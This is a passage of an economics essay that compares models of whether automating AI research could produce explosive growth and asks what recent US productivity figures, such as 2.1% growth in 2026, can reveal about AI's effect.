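Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a more dramatic result by modelling research as a network of fields. By explosive growth they mean growth whose rate keeps rising. Ideas still get harder to find, but if machines do the research, two feedback loops push the other way:

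- Progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others. Better software helps engineers design better chips, for example, and those chips can run more AI researchers.
- Higher output pays for more research, which raises output again.

Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single field does so alone. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Like Jones and Tonetti's infinite incomes, this result is better read as a sign of rapid acceleration than as a forecast.

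Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework to add the economic loop to their own condition. They estimate the strength of the loop through algorithms at 0.56, so the economic loop would have to supply the other 0.44. If computing makes up two-thirds of research effort, then by their figures output would have to rise by about 4% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, output would have had to nearly double over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and the national economy grew far less than that.

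But "output" here can also mean one company's revenue, and Anthropic's has been growing about tenfold a year. Even if better models explain only part of that growth, an AI company can pay for much of its own acceleration while national output barely changes. This can't continue once the company needs more chips, electricity or customers than the rest of the economy can provide.

### The premise they disagree on

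Despite their different forecasts, both sides model automation as leading to new ideas, which lead to more automation, and both accept that some tasks can hold this process back. They disagree about how quickly machines will take over the tasks they can't yet do, many of them physical. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. Jones and Tonetti estimate the speed of automation from past decades, and at that speed the last bottlenecks remain for a long time.

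Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found a similar pattern among experts. The experts' disagreement came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon it would arrive.

Anthropic's research institute has published a paper by Jones and Anton Korinek, one of Davidson's co-authors. In the paper's most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32% higher than it would have been without AI and is growing by 15% a year. Hardly any of this comes from faster research, since the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger.

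The research effect in Korinek and colleagues' model is limited partly because AI doesn't change the share of GDP that goes to research, so research spending rises only by the same percentage as GDP. The return to research is also low, at about 0.35 for the economy as a whole, compared with about 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation for AI. With a return of 0.35, permanently doubling research effort would eventually enlarge the stock of ideas by about 27%, and most of that gain would take decades. Korinek and colleagues regard their research effect as a likely lower bound because new ideas don't lead to further automation in their model, an assumption that also rules out explosive growth.

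Jones's premise seems more likely to hold for the next few years, because laboratories, factories and clinical trials still need a lot of physical work. His evidence is weaker over a longer period, because past machines automated parts of research but none could do most of the thinking. The historical pace of automation may therefore be a poor guide to what happens once machines can do that.

### What productivity growth of 2.1% can show

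The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Average income per person, a related measure, has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. AI has not yet visibly raised economic growth above its usual range.

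But the figure would look much the same even if AI research were accelerating rapidly. If AI companies produced 0.5% of national output, for example, doubling their productivity would give the national figure a one-time increase of only about 0.5%. Most other companies have seen little effect from AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, less than half a percentage point a year.

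Nobody knows what growth would have been without AI, either. In slides for a talk based on his essay, Jones suggests that the great inventions of the past may have kept growth from slowing. If so, AI could be contributing a great deal even if growth stays near 2%. Output per hour also leaves out some of the benefits of research. A drug that gives people ten more healthy years after they retire might hardly affect it.

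A jump to 4% would also be hard to interpret. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) points out that an invention such as the light bulb raises productivity growth only while people are adopting it, whereas one that helps people make further discoveries, such as the microscope, can raise growth for much longer. Both kinds of invention could produce the same statistics for the first few years.

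Korinek and colleagues think the muted data so far fit either a modest effect or the very beginning of an extreme one, since almost all the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027. Productivity growth still at about 2% a year in 2030 would rule out their extreme scenario, but AI companies could still be improving their models very quickly.
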